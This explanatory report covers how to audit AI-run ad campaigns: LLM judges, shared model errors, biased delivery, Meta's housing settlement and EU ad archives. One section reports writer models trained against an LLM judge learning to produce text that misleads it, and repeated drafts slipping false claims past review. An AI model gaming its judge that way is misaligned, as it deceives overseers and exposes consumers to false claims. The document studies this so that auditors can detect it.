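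The fall in wrongful suspensions is more informative. Google reports that they fell by 80% in 2025, while total suspensions fell by only 36%. The share of suspensions that were wrong must have fallen by about two-thirds, for example from 10% to 3%. Google didn't publish the actual share. It presumably learns of most mistakes when advertisers appeal, so its count would miss businesses that gave up without appealing.

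### Amazon's test on 150,000 ads

People can only find out what an automated review misses by reading messages that it accepted. *LLMs for Customized Marketing Content Generation and Evaluation at Scale* (Liu, Haque and colleagues, 2025) describes how Amazon did this for a system that writes search ads for an online shop. For each of 10,000 search keywords, the system looked up matching products and had Anthropic's Claude Haiku write 12 headlines and 3 descriptions. Human reviewers then checked all 150,000 texts and rejected 2.79% of them.

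The automated review first applied fixed rules that blocked offensive language, words such as "sale" and "clearance", and texts too similar to others for the same keyword. An LLM judge then gave each remaining text two scores from 0 to 5, one for its relevance to the keyword and the products and one for whether it was general enough to suit everyone searching for that keyword. The system rejected any text with either score below a set threshold.

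The automated review and the human reviewers agreed on 89.57% of the texts. That sounds impressive, but accepting every text without reading any would have produced 97.21% agreement. The percentages in the paper translate into these counts:

| | Automated review rejected | Automated review accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People rejected | 1,890 | 2,295 | 4,185 |
| People accepted | 13,350 | 132,465 | 145,815 |
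| Total | 15,240 | 134,760 | 150,000 |

Measured against the human decisions, the review caught 1,890 of 4,185 bad texts, a recall of 45%, and missed the other 2,295. It rejected 15,240 texts in total, so its precision was about 12%. The review still improved the ads somewhat, lowering the share of bad texts from 2.79% of those written to 1.70% of those accepted.

Making the judge stricter helped very little. When Liu, Haque and colleagues raised the relevance threshold from 2 to 4, the share of bad texts it missed fell from 55% to 35%, but the share of all texts it rejected rose from 10% to 37%. Only about 2% of the roughly 40,000 additional rejections were texts that people had also rejected. Rejecting the same number at random from the texts accepted at the lower threshold would have caught almost as many bad ones.

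Improving the system that writes the messages helped far more than the judge did. In an earlier test, that system chose products by similarity of meaning and confused Stanley Cup water bottles with the ice hockey trophy. People rejected 15% of its texts. The rejection rate fell to 2.79% in the later test, after Amazon switched to the products shoppers see when they search its site. A firm with a limited budget should probably correct the facts its system writes from before it spends much on a judge.

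The test shows little about how well the judge catches harmful messages. Human reviewers rejected texts mostly for irrelevance (48.64% of rejections) or for being too specific (22.49%). Only 13.92% of rejections, about 580 texts, were for overclaiming, the fault that matters most in the toothbrush example. The reviewers found no unsafe or toxic texts. The 45% recall is an average across all these reasons, so recall for overclaims could be much higher or lower.

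Amazon's AI review cost 1/200 as much as human review and took 1/42 of the time. In the production system that Liu, Haque and colleagues describe, people might check the ads for 1,000 keywords a day out of 20 million. At 15 texts per keyword, that is 15,000 texts out of 300 million, or about 83 hours of reading at twenty seconds each. If the judge rejected 10% of the texts, as it did in the test, it would reject about 30 million a day. People couldn't check that many, so the system has to act on rejections by itself, which is acceptable only because wrongly discarding a draft does little harm.

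People use the daily sample to correct the judge. A more advanced LLM compares their decisions with the judge's and suggests changes to its instructions. In a smaller test, though, the thresholds this LLM proposed gave an accuracy of 52%, compared with 67% to 71% for thresholds set by experts.

An LLM trained on one platform's rules can do much better, at least on a test set. In *BLM-Guard*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model on the policies of Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company. It reached 97.6% precision and 96.2% recall on a curated set of video ads, compared with 57.6% recall without the training. Precision could be far lower in live traffic, where violations are rarer. The paper reports that the trained model recognised 98.6% of harmless ads when it graded severity, but 78.1% in a simple yes-or-no test. If 1% of live ads broke the rules, about 41% of the model's flags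 would be correct at the first rate and about 4% at the second.

### How good are the human reviewers?

Amazon's comparison treats the human decisions as correct, but when Amazon rechecked a sample, it found mistakes in 29% of the rejections and 3% of the acceptances. At those rates, about 1,200 of the 4,185 rejected texts were fine, and about 4,400 of the accepted texts should have been rejected. The human reviewers would have caught about 3,000 of roughly 7,300 bad texts, a recall of about 40%.

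The automated review may therefore be much better or much worse than it looks. Some of its 13,350 apparent false alarms could be real faults that people overlooked, and some of its 1,890 apparently correct rejections could repeat human mistakes. Its true recall could be from about 9% to 85%, depending on how the mistakes overlap. Amazon could narrow this range by having several careful people recheck two random samples, one of texts on which the judge and the reviewers disagreed and one of texts on which they agreed.

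*AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi and colleagues, 2025) concluded that professional reviewers were more accurate than AI models at classifying videos, but that AI was cheaper. The comparison was by Zefr, a company that helps advertisers avoid appearing beside unsuitable videos, and used 1,500 videos in categories such as drugs and military conflict. It favoured people because professional reviewers had also produced the reference labels, and the AI models tested, such as GPT-4o, are now old. Deciding whether a video shows alcohol is also a different task from deciding whether a health claim has evidence behind it.

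An auditor therefore shouldn't assume that either human or AI reviewers are accurate. People can miss a lot even when they work carefully, as the two who read the same coffee-ordering conversations did. But tired or distracted people tend to make different mistakes from one another, whereas an AI judge given the same instructions each time may miss the same false claim in all 10,000 messages that contain it.

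### Shared blind spots

A second AI system helps most when it catches the first one's mistakes. If the toothbrush company's writing model wrongly treats it as true that electric brushes remove all plaque, a reviewing model with similar training may make the same mistake and approve the headline.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often this happens. Suppose two models each judge a set of false claims, and accept shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of them by mistake. If *ρ* is the correlation between their mistakes, the share of false claims that both accept is:

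*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) × √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

If one model accepts 10% of false claims, another accepts 5%, and their mistakes are independent, 0.5% of false claims get past both. If the first model also makes every mistake the second makes, 5% get past both. If their mistakes have a correlation of 0.25, about the average that Gorbett and colleagues measured between models' answers, 2.1% get past both. A firm that assumed independence would then underestimate that share by a factor of four.

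Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models on five sets of simple claims. On average, two models both accepted 13.3% of the false claims. In the worst case, 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false. Neither model in a pair had written the claims, and the researchers warn that mistakes may overlap more when one model judges another's text.

Using a reviewing model from a different company than the writing model helps less than one might expect. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared over 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. Goel and colleagues found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines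 AI Oversight* (2025) that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. A more capable reviewing model makes fewer mistakes, but a larger share of them may be mistakes that the writing model also makes.

Gorbett and colleagues measured the benefit of mixing model families by reading the models' internal activity instead of their answers. Choosing models from different families cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the activity, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Each model's own accuracy mattered more, so a firm should choose the judge that makes the fewest mistakes on the firm's own messages, even if it comes from the same company as the writer.

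Adding more judges has the same limitation. If *n* judges' mistakes have an average correlation of *ρ*, they provide about as much information as *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent judges. *SynthAVE* (2026) tested 21 versions of an AI judge on product data from online shops and measured a correlation of 0.36, which made the 21 judges equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones. With that correlation, no number of judges could be equivalent to more than 2.8. The panel still did better than any single judge. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) found that nine judges from seven model families were equivalent to only two or two and a half independent ones, so a unanimous verdict from all nine is much weaker evidence than it appears. Kohli also found that using more than five judges brought almost no benefit.

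Some shared mistakes may come from unclear criteria. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared LLM judges with a different, cheaper kind of AI judge and found that the LLMs repeated nearly all of the other judge's confident errors. One possible reason is that the human labels followed unwritten conventions. If so, a firm could fix some errors by adding those conventions to the judge's instructions.

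An AI judge may also favor the kind of text that an AI writes. In a test on sections of academic papers, *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) found that ordinary LLM judges preferred AI-written text to the work of human experts between 63.5% and 84.6% of the time. The result reversed when the judges used criteria adjusted to match expert writing. The test didn't cover advertising, but it suggests that an auditor shouldn't ask a judge whether a message is good. A judge's preferences are less likely to affect its answer to a narrower question, such as whether the company's study supports the claim.

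One check can expose some shared mistakes without any human labels. The auditor asks each judge whether an electric brush removes more plaque than a manual one and, in a separate question, whether it removes less. A judge that answers yes to both has contradicted itself, and two judges that both do so must share a mistake. After Gorbett and colleagues corrected for models' tendency to answer yes, this check exposed between 30% and 78% of the shared mistakes in the models' answers. It can't detect the rest, where both judges answer yes to the false claim and no to the true one.

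### When the writer learns to pass the judge

An AI-run campaign can also get a bad message past a judge by trying repeatedly. Wallace and colleagues note that bad advertisers submit many similar ads in the hope that some will get through. An honest firm's system may do the same unintentionally. Suppose the toothbrush company's product description wrongly states that the brush removes all plaque, so every draft repeats the claim in different words. If the judge has an 80% chance of catching each draft, and its mistakes are independent, there is an 89% chance that at least one of ten drafts passes. The campaign can then show that draft to everyone. Limiting the number of attempts would help, as would alerting a person when the judge keeps rejecting the same claim.

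The problem can grow if the firm trains the writer on the judge's decisions. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained small models to earn high scores from an LLM judge, then had a stronger model score the results. Simple judges kept raising the trained models' scores, while the stronger model began to rate them lower. When the judges reasoned before answering, the stronger model gave high scores too, but the trained models had earned them by learning to produce text that misled it. The same strategy also misled GPT-4.1, the judge in a popular test of AI models. Agreement between two judges is therefore weak evidence of quality once a writer has trained against one of them.

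Companies already train ad-writing systems this way, for legitimate reasons. The Chinese technology company Tencent rejects millions of ads a day, and many advertisers need help fixing them. *R^3* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that rewrites the text of rejected video ads. One reward in its training comes from the platform's own violation detector. The full training raised the share of compliant rewrites from 82.58% to 85.50%. When the detector was the main reward, compliance reached 89.94%, but the model changed about 11 sentences per ad instead of 8. Tencent therefore added rewards for making few changes and preserving the meaning.

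The rewritten ads may well be more honest, since removing "No. 1" or an invented success rate usually makes an ad more accurate. But a higher pass rate alone doesn't prove this, because the model could earn the same reward by using exaggerations that the detector misses. Chen, Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they trained the model for one moderation system and that it may adapt poorly if the rules change.

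Firms that want to prevent drift can include accuracy in the score that guides the campaign. This discourages false claims, but the writer can then learn to satisfy the judge that measures accuracy. A firm can reduce this risk by using one judge to guide the writer and a second for the audit, and never feeding the second judge's verdicts back into the campaign. Because the two judges will miss some of the same faults, people also need to read a random sample of the messages that both accepted. If the judges reject fewer messages each month but people keep finding the same share of faulty messages in that sample, the writer has probably become better at passing the review without becoming more accurate.

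## How can an audit find harmful targeting when each message looks acceptable?

A licensed lender might use an AI-run campaign to sell short-term loans. One variant reads "Borrow $500 today, repay $620 in three months", followed by the correct annual interest rate and the legally required warning. A lawyer and an LLM judge would both approve it. The loan may be useful to someone whose car has broken down a week before payday, but it will probably harm someone who reads the same message after missing payments on three other loans.

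The campaign can drift towards people in debt without anyone asking for it. Suppose they make up 10% of the audience and apply for the loan on 3% of impressions, compared with 0.5% for everyone else. If the system reallocates impressions by the same rule as in the toothbrush headline example, people in debt receive 10% of them in the first round, 40% in the second and 80% in the third. The system can do this without data on who is in debt, because a search for debt advice or a visit to a rival lender predicts an application just as well. The text never changes, so an auditor who reads only the messages would find no violations.

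To find harmful targeting, an auditor has to connect the messages to the people who receive them. The auditor can do this using delivery logs, invented recipients or volunteers.

### Comparing groups in the delivery logs

A firm or platform that records who received each message can compare groups directly. The auditor first chooses an outcome, such as impressions of the loan offer or the interest rate each person was quoted, and the groups to compare. The next step is to set a baseline, usually the mix of people who could have received the message. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, describe the measure that Meta uses for housing ads:

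skew = ½ × sum over groups of |share of eligible audience − share of impressions|

In the lender's second round, people in debt were 10% of the eligible audience and received 40% of the impressions, while everyone else was 90% of the audience and received 60%. The skew is ½ × (30% + 30%), or 30%, which is the share of impressions that would have to move from people in debt to other people to match the baseline.

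A badly chosen baseline can hide harmful targeting. If the system first narrowed the eligible audience to poor neighbourhoods, the recipients could match that audience exactly and show no skew. The auditor should also compare recipients with a wider group, such as all the lender's customers. Counting impressions instead of people can mislead too. Imana and colleagues point out that an ad shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman has no gender skew on Meta's measure. If the ad offers a loan, that woman may be the person the auditor most needs to find.

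An auditor also can't tell from logs alone what caused a difference. People in debt might see more loan ads because the system targets them, because they spend more time online, or because other advertisers avoid them, so showing them ads costs less. For its own emails, the lender can separate the effect of the AI's targeting from other causes by sending a small share of offers to randomly chosen customers. If people in debt make up 10% of the random recipients and 40% of those the AI chose, the AI's selection caused the difference.

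### Testing with matched profiles

Economists have long tested for discrimination by sending employers pairs of applications that differ in one detail. In a US experiment published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan found that résumés with white-sounding names received about 50% more callbacks than equivalent résumés with Black-sounding names.

An auditor can test a message-writing system in a similar way. They write profiles that resemble real customers, copy each one and change a single trait in the copy. A test version of the system, which must not learn from the exercise, then writes a message for each profile. Because a language model may write two different messages for the same person, the auditor should also submit some pairs of identical profiles to see how much variation is random. People or an LLM then label the messages without seeing the profiles.

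Researchers have run simpler versions of this test. *Towards Equitable AI* (2025) used ChatGPT to write 1,700 marketing slogans for financial products, an average of 100 for each of 17 groups. One group was "any individual", and the others were defined by traits such as age, income and marital status. The study compared each group's slogans with those for "any individual" using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the whole spread of scores and can detect differences that an average would hide.

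In *Who Gets Which Message?* (2026), three language models wrote messages about climate change for men, women, and younger and older people. Messages for men and younger people tended to be more assertive, while those for women and older people tended to be warmer and softer. These differences grew when the prompts contained more context. AI-run campaigns usually have a lot of context about each customer, so a test that uses profiles with little detail could understate the differences in a live campaign. The study didn't measure how the messages affected readers, and consumer advertising may produce different gaps.

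Suppose the lender's auditor wants to know whether any of 20 traits makes the system more likely to use pressure, such as "decide tonight". The traits include a missed payment and being over 65. About 10% of emails to the unaltered profiles contain pressure, and the auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 15%. The number of pairs needed for one trait is roughly:

*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

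Here *p*₁ is 0.10 and *p*₂ is 0.15. The value of *z*₁ depends on the false-alarm risk the auditor accepts, and *z*₂ is 0.84 for an 80% chance of detection. If the auditor tested one trait and accepted the usual 5% risk, *z*₁ would be 1.96 and *n* would be about 680.

With 20 independent tests, however, a 5% risk on each gives a 64% chance of at least one false alarm if none of the traits matters. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each trait must pass a threshold of 0.25%. This raises *z*₁ to 3.02 and *n* to about 1,300. The auditor can reuse the 1,300 unaltered emails for every trait, so the whole test takes 1,300 + 20 × 1,300 = 27,300 emails. One person would need about 152 hours to read them at twenty seconds each.

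The table gives invented results for two traits.

| Trait added | Pairs with pressure only when the trait is present | Pairs with pressure only when it is absent | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payment | 145 | 80 | 0.000015 |
| Over 65 | 112 | 80 | 0.021 |

McNemar's test, used here, ignores pairs in which both emails contain pressure or neither does. If a trait made no difference, the remaining pairs should split about evenly, like coin tosses. The p-value is the chance of a split at least as uneven as the observed one if the trait made no difference. The p-value for missed payments is well below the corrected threshold of 0.0025. The result for age would have passed if age had been the only trait tested, but because 20 traits were tested, it only justifies testing age again on new profiles.

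The auditor still has to decide which differences are harmful, preferably before seeing the results. A warmer tone for older customers may be harmless or even welcome, but leaving out the total cost of the loan is harmful. The audit also has to consider combinations of traits, since the system might pressure only older customers who have also missed a payment. Combinations are harder to cover because 20 traits form 190 pairs.

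Identical wording doesn't prove the targeting is fair. The lender's system could write the same email for everyone but send it mostly to people in debt. If the firm controls the mailing, the auditor can run the matched profiles through the selection step too and record who would get an email. An outsider can't do that with Facebook's ad auction.

### Collecting the ads that volunteers receive

Outsiders can instead ask people to share the ads they see. Volunteers answer questions about themselves and install a browser plugin that copies each sponsored post. Researchers then label the ads and compare what different groups saw. In one panel of 132 Americans, deceptive Facebook ads were concentrated among a minority of participants. Australian researchers have since worked with a much larger panel.

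*When Ads Become Profiles* (Chen, Tag and colleagues, 2025) analysed 435,314 ad impressions collected from 891 Australian Facebook users between 2021 and 2023. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash sorted the ads into categories. A statistical model then compared the number of gambling or political ads each person saw each week with the total number of ads they saw, so that heavy users would not distort the result. It also held the other recorded traits constant. For each kind of ad, the table shows how many times as often one group saw it as another group did.

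| Comparison | Gambling ads | Political ads |
|---|---|---|
| Men and women | 2.25 | 1.63 |
| Jobseekers and full-time workers | 2.89 | 1.84 |
| People who left school before year 12 and people with a bachelor's degree | 2.48 | No significant difference |
| Labor supporters and people with no party | No significant difference | 1.51 |
| Greens supporters and people with no party | No significant difference | 1.49 |
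| People aged 55–64 and 25–34 | No significant difference | 1.54 |

Before adjustment for other traits, 37% of jobseekers and 18% of full-time workers saw at least one gambling ad. Alcohol ads also went more to men, but not to poorer or less educated people. The researchers found no sign that ads for education and jobs systematically left anyone out.

The gambling result is worrying because unemployment and low education are known risk factors for gambling harm, but the evidence is weaker than it might seem from the 435,000 impressions. Only 34 participants were jobseekers and 45 had left school before year 12. The 95% confidence interval for jobseekers runs from 1.3 to 6.3. The income pattern is also less clear than the paper implies. People earning A$104,000 to A$155,999 saw 2.19 times as many gambling ads as the highest earners, slightly above the 2.02 times for people earning about A$21,000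 to A$26,000.

Chen, Tag and colleagues treat any p-value below 0.05 as significant, though they make about 30 comparisons for each kind of ad. A Bonferroni correction would lower the threshold to about 0.0017. The difference between men and women would still be significant for both gambling and political ads. The gambling results for jobseekers (p = 0.008) and early school leavers (p = 0.007) would not, so they are strong leads to check with a larger panel.

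The participants were also unusual. About 62% were men, 76% had a degree and only 3% supported the Liberal–National Coalition, one of Australia's two main political forces. The plugin recorded ads on computers but not phones. The researchers also couldn't tell whether gambling firms had chosen these audiences, Facebook's software had found them, or the users had clicked on such ads before. A volunteer panel can show that a group is seeing too many harmful ads, but finding out why requires access to the campaign.

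Collecting ads also creates a privacy risk. Chen, Tag and colleagues report that when Gemini saw only the ads, it placed 81% of participants in the right age bracket or the one next to it. It did much less well on politics, identifying about 42% of party preferences, compared with 37% for always guessing Labor. In the 2026 version of their paper, they found that this profiling cost 223 times less than having people do it, and warned that a coupon finder or ad blocker could secretly collect the same material. Researchers therefore need to protect a volunteer's ads as carefully as their questionnaire, even after removing the name.

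### How experiments isolated delivery skew

Researchers can find the cause of a skew more easily when they place the ads themselves. On Meta, ads compete in an auction to appear to each person. Each ad's score is the advertiser's bid multiplied by the estimated chance that the person will click or take another desired action, plus a quality score. Suppose an employer bids $1 for everyone on a job ad, and the software estimates that 2% of men and 1% of women will click. Leaving quality aside, the ad scores 0.02 for men and 0.01 for women. If a rival ad scores 0.015 for both, the job ad wins every auction for men and loses every auction for women, although the employer asked to reach everyone.

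In *Discrimination through Optimization* (2019), Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues tested this by running pairs of ads at the same time, with the same budget and target audience. Anything outside the ads, such as the number of women online that day, affected both, so a difference in who saw them had to come from how the platform treated their content. In the most extreme cases, the audience was 90% male for ads for timber industry jobs and 85% female for ads for supermarket cashier jobs. The researchers also made some images almost transparent, so that they looked blank to people but software could still read them. The skew remained, so people's reactions to the pictures could not have caused it.

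A platform could still argue that different jobs suit different people. In 2021, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann addressed this objection by comparing ads for pairs of jobs that required similar qualifications. One pair was for delivery drivers at Domino's, where most drivers were men, and at Instacart, where more were women. Facebook showed the Domino's ad to a higher proportion of men than the Instacart ad, but the researchers found no such skew on LinkedIn.

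### The Meta housing settlement

In June 2022 the US Justice Department sued Meta over its housing ads, alleging that the company had deliberately classified users by traits such as race and sex and that its algorithms affected groups unequally. The parties settled at once. Meta paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum, according to the Justice Department's summary. It also agreed to build the Variance Reduction System, which measures a housing ad's skew by sex and estimated race while it runs. When a group is seeing too little of an ad, the system raises the bid for people likely to correct the balance and can lower it for others.

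The settlement set a target for the share of housing ads whose skew had to stay below 10%, and another for 5%. Guidehouse, a consulting firm that Meta proposed and paid with the government's consent, checked the figures every four months. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) covers May to August 2024. These are the results for ads with more than 1,000 impressions:

| Requirement | Target share of ads | Reported share |
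|---|---|---|
| Skew by sex of 10% or less | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Skew by sex of 5% or less | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Skew by estimated race of 10% or less | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Skew by estimated race of 5% or less | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Guidehouse's figures matched Meta's exactly, but this is weak confirmation because Guidehouse calculated them from totals that Meta supplied. Guidehouse also tested the method on artificial data but ran no ads of its own.

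Imana and colleagues ran 36 paired experiments, showing the same ad with and without the housing label that turns the system on and spending $20 on each version over 24 hours. The ads were for products such as golf and hair care, because Meta requires the label on real housing ads and may reject ads that lack it. In the 18 experiments that tested race, skew exceeded 10% every time without the system. With the system on, skew was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. The researchers couldn't see Meta's baseline, so they estimated it from the average audience of the ads with the system on, which makes those ads look closer to the baseline. But the system clearly changed delivery. One hair-care ad's audience was 60–65% Black without the housing label and 43–44% Black with it.

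Meta's system made delivery fairer, but on average, ads using it reached 9.8% fewer people and cost 12% more per person reached. In four of six comparisons with the hair-care ad, both groups saw less of it. If the same happened with a housing ad, the system would have reduced inequality by showing the opportunity to fewer people. Imana and colleagues also tried splitting the advertiser's budget between groups, which reached more people in every group at a lower cost than Meta's system.

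The targets also count each ad equally, regardless of how many impressions it receives. In a sample of 32,867 political ads on Meta, the largest 19% received 79% of the impressions. If housing ads follow a similar pattern, Meta could meet the 81% target for race while leaving most impressions uncorrected. Imana and colleagues don't show that Meta did this, but they recommend setting separate targets for small and large ads, and measuring people reached instead of impressions. Upturn's *Minimum Standards and an Evaluation of Meta's Variance Reduction System* (2025) presents their analysis for lawyers and enforcement agencies.

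Meta voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads, where it worked less well. When the same hair-care ad carried a job or credit label, its audience was still 55–60% Black. This test used only one ad and three audiences, but it suggests that Meta applied looser standards when no court required strict ones.

The settlement guaranteed court oversight and regular reviews only until 27 June 2026, according to the Justice Department. Similar federal cases have also become less likely because the president ordered agencies in April 2025 to give low priority to cases based on unequal effects. Those are usually the easiest cases to bring when nobody intended the skew.

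Chen, Tag and colleagues suggest also using Meta's system for gambling and political ads. But it was designed to share out opportunities, and an equal share of gambling ads could still be too many for someone with a gambling problem. Their other suggestion, limiting how often vulnerable people see such ads, fits this harm better.

### Rulings and targeting bans in Europe

Global Witness, a campaign group, paid Facebook to show ads for real jobs with neutral pictures and wording. Facebook showed the ads for mechanics mostly to men and the ads for teachers mostly to women, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi* (2026). On 18 February 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled that Meta should have monitored and adjusted its algorithm to prevent this (Dotto, 2025, *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European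 human rights body rules*). The law firm Prakken d'Oliveira says the institute classed the practice as indirect discrimination. The institute did not find age discrimination, although the ads also reached some age groups more than others.

France's rights watchdog reached a similar conclusion about gender on 10 October 2025 and gave Meta three months to fix the problem. Meta rejected that ruling, according to *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm*. In the Dutch case, it had argued that the Netherlands had no jurisdiction over it. Neither decision binds Meta as a court judgment would, but both show that a simple paired-ad test can persuade a regulator without access to the platform's data.

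The EU also restricts the information platforms can use to choose recipients. Under the Digital Services Act, online platforms may not show ads based on profiling with sensitive data, which includes health, ethnicity, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation. They may not profile a user for advertising at all if they are reasonably certain the user is a minor. Since October 2025, separate rules have required a person's explicit consent before anyone uses their data to target political ads online, and have banned profiling with sensitive data for these ads even with consent.

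These bans would not stop the lender, because debt and unemployment aren't on the list of sensitive data. The Digital Services Act covers ads on platforms but not a firm's own emails and texts, which are subject to general data protection law.

So far, outsiders have mostly caught violations by looking at the targeting options advertisers selected. In 2024 LinkedIn stopped letting advertisers in the EU target members of particular groups, after campaigners complained that membership could reveal sensitive traits. That December, the EU's data protection supervisor reprimanded the European Commission for an ad campaign on X that used keywords linked to political views. In July 2025 several organisations complained to regulators about other advertisers on X, using targeting details from the platform's ad archive.

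An AI-run campaign may have no sensitive targeting option for an auditor to find. The advertiser enters a country and a budget, and the system might learn by itself that people who read about a certain illness are good customers. The yearly audits that EU law requires of the largest platforms cover the bans on such profiling, but checking the advertiser's menu for "diabetes" would miss it. An auditor has to test the system's behaviour, for example by giving two accounts the same history except for visits to diabetes websites and comparing their ads. The same method works for minors. If two accounts with identical interests give their ages as 15 and 25, only the older one's ads should follow those interests.

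### The need for sensitive data

An auditor needs some information about customers' ethnicity to check whether a campaign treats ethnic groups equally, but EU law restricts the use of that information even for fairness tests. A firm that deletes the information protects its customers' privacy but can no longer check whether its system is using a substitute for ethnicity, such as postcodes.

Meta doesn't store its users' race, so for the housing settlement it estimates race from surname and area. Suppose half the people in a country who have a certain surname are Black and half are white, and a Black person is three times as likely as a white person to live in a certain area. The method gives someone with that surname in that area a 75% chance of being Black. Meta applies a 50% threshold and adds random noise to the totals to protect individuals. Guidehouse found that the measured skew changed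 with the threshold.

Errors in such estimates usually make a skew look smaller. If two groups are the same size and the method misclassifies 20% of each, a true gap of 30 percentage points shrinks to 18. Estimates are also noisy for small groups, and Meta leaves out some ads because their audiences are too small. In the EU, estimating ethnicity doesn't avoid the legal problem, because an estimate of a sensitive trait can itself count as sensitive data.

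Imana and colleagues used public records instead. North Carolina's voter register lists each voter's race, so they could build balanced audiences and infer recipients' race from where the ads appeared. Few countries publish anything similar. Asking people for consent is the simplest legal route, but those who agree may differ from those who don't, as the Australian panel shows. An independent body could also hold the sensitive data, match it with the firm's delivery logs and return only group totals, so that the firm never learns anyone's ethnicity.

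A narrow exception in the EU's AI Act lets providers of high-risk AI systems use sensitive data to find and correct bias if other data, including artificial data, would not be enough. They must delete the sensitive data afterwards. Systems for targeting job ads are on the high-risk list, but those for advertising loans or gambling generally aren't. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the exception to other AI systems.

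Matched-profile tests avoid much of the dilemma because an auditor can give a fictional customer any religion or illness without using a real person's data. But the tests show only how the system reacts to the traits in a profile, not how many real people with those traits received a harmful message.

The lender has less excuse for not testing, because it already knows which customers have missed payments and EU law treats that information as ordinary personal data. It still needs a lawful reason to use the records for an audit, but it can compare the offers sent to customers in arrears with those sent to everyone else without asking anyone about their ethnicity, health or beliefs.

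## What do public archives of political ads let outsiders check?

The lender can check its targeting against its own list of customers in arrears, but a journalist has to work with whatever the lender or the platform publishes. Political advertising has the longest record of such publication. In 2018 Meta and Google opened ad archives where anyone could look up who had paid for a political ad, when it ran and roughly how many people saw it.

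Public archives of political ads work well for adding up what known parties spend openly. They are much less reliable for finding ads whose buyers hid the political purpose, and they were designed for finished ads that don't change.

### Why platforms opened archives

Opponents of a candidate can usually watch the candidate's television ads. A Facebook ad appears only to the people the advertiser or delivery system picks, so a candidate could promise lower taxes to one group and higher spending to another without either group finding out. In September 2017 Facebook disclosed that accounts run from Russia had spent about $100,000 on some 3,000 ads between 2015 and 2017, a period that included the 2016 US election. Journalists had been unable to look up those ads.

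US senators proposed the Honest Ads Act, which would have required large platforms to keep a public file of political ads. Congress never passed it, but Facebook opened its own archive in May 2018 and Google followed in August.

### How an ad gets into Meta's library

According to Meta's *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (2025), buyers of political ads must first prove who they are and where they live, and add a "paid for by" line. Meta then stores the ads in its public Ad Library with information about targeting and spending. Its software and reviewers also look for political ads whose buyers skipped these steps.

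Meta's definition of political ads covers social issues as well as candidates and parties. *How (and why) to fix political ads in the EU*, by Who Targets Me, a group that tracks online campaigning, describes this wide definition as a way to make more advertisers identify themselves. It also notes that Meta's systems wrongly class thousands of ads as political each year, including some from solar panel installers and musicians.

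For a political ad, Meta's ad library shows the text and pictures, the payer, the dates, and ranges for the money spent and the number of impressions. It also breaks down the audience by age, gender and place. Meta keeps the entry for seven years. Entries for non-political ads have less detail, and in much of the world they stay in the library only while the ads are running.

Because of that difference, an undeclared political ad can disappear from public view. Suppose advertisers run 1,000 political ads and fail to declare 100 of them. Meta catches 40 and adds them to the political archive. The other 60 are listed as ordinary ads and disappear when they stop running. A researcher who searches a month later finds 940 political ads, and every undeclared ad among them is one that Meta caught. Meta's enforcement would look perfect, for the same reason that Google's 99% figure does. Researchers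 who want to measure how many undeclared political ads a platform misses have to save copies of ordinary ads while they run.

An auditor needs bulk access to the library to draw a random sample of ads. Software can request many records at once through an API. An auditor who types keywords into the library's search page sees only ads containing those words, so they can find examples of a fault but can't measure how common it is.

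### The EU's two systems

The Digital Services Act requires every platform with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to keep an archive of all its ads, including commercial ones. Each entry must show the ad's content, the advertiser, the payer, the dates, the main targeting criteria and the number of people reached. The platform must keep the entry for a year after the ad last appeared. A political ad therefore stays visible long enough to study even if the advertiser didn't declare it as political, though the law doesn't require the platform to publish what the ad cost.

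The act makes an exception for ads that a platform removes because they are illegal or break its rules. The archive must leave out the content of these ads and the names of the advertiser and payer, and give the reason for the removal instead. This stops the archive from republishing scams, but if a platform takes down a headline claiming that a toothbrush removes all plaque, outsiders may learn that an ad broke the rules without being able to read it.

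A separate EU law, the regulation on the transparency and targeting of political advertising, has applied in full since 10 October 2025. It requires political ads, online and offline, to carry a label and a notice with details such as the payer, the cost and any targeting. Sponsors must declare that an ad is political. The law also requires the European Commission to build a single public repository of online political ads.

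| | Archives under the Digital Services Act | European repository for political ads |
|---|---|---|
| Ads covered | All ads on the largest platforms | All online political ads published in the EU or aimed at its residents |
| Kept after the ad last ran | One year | Seven years |
| State in late 2026 | In operation, with uneven quality | Voluntary pilot |

The pilot of the EU's political ad repository opened on 12 October 2026. According to The Brussels Times' *New EU political ad repository targets transparency after regulation takes effect* (2026), publishers won't have to use the repository until its official launch, and the Commission has not set a date for the launch.

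### How good are the archives?

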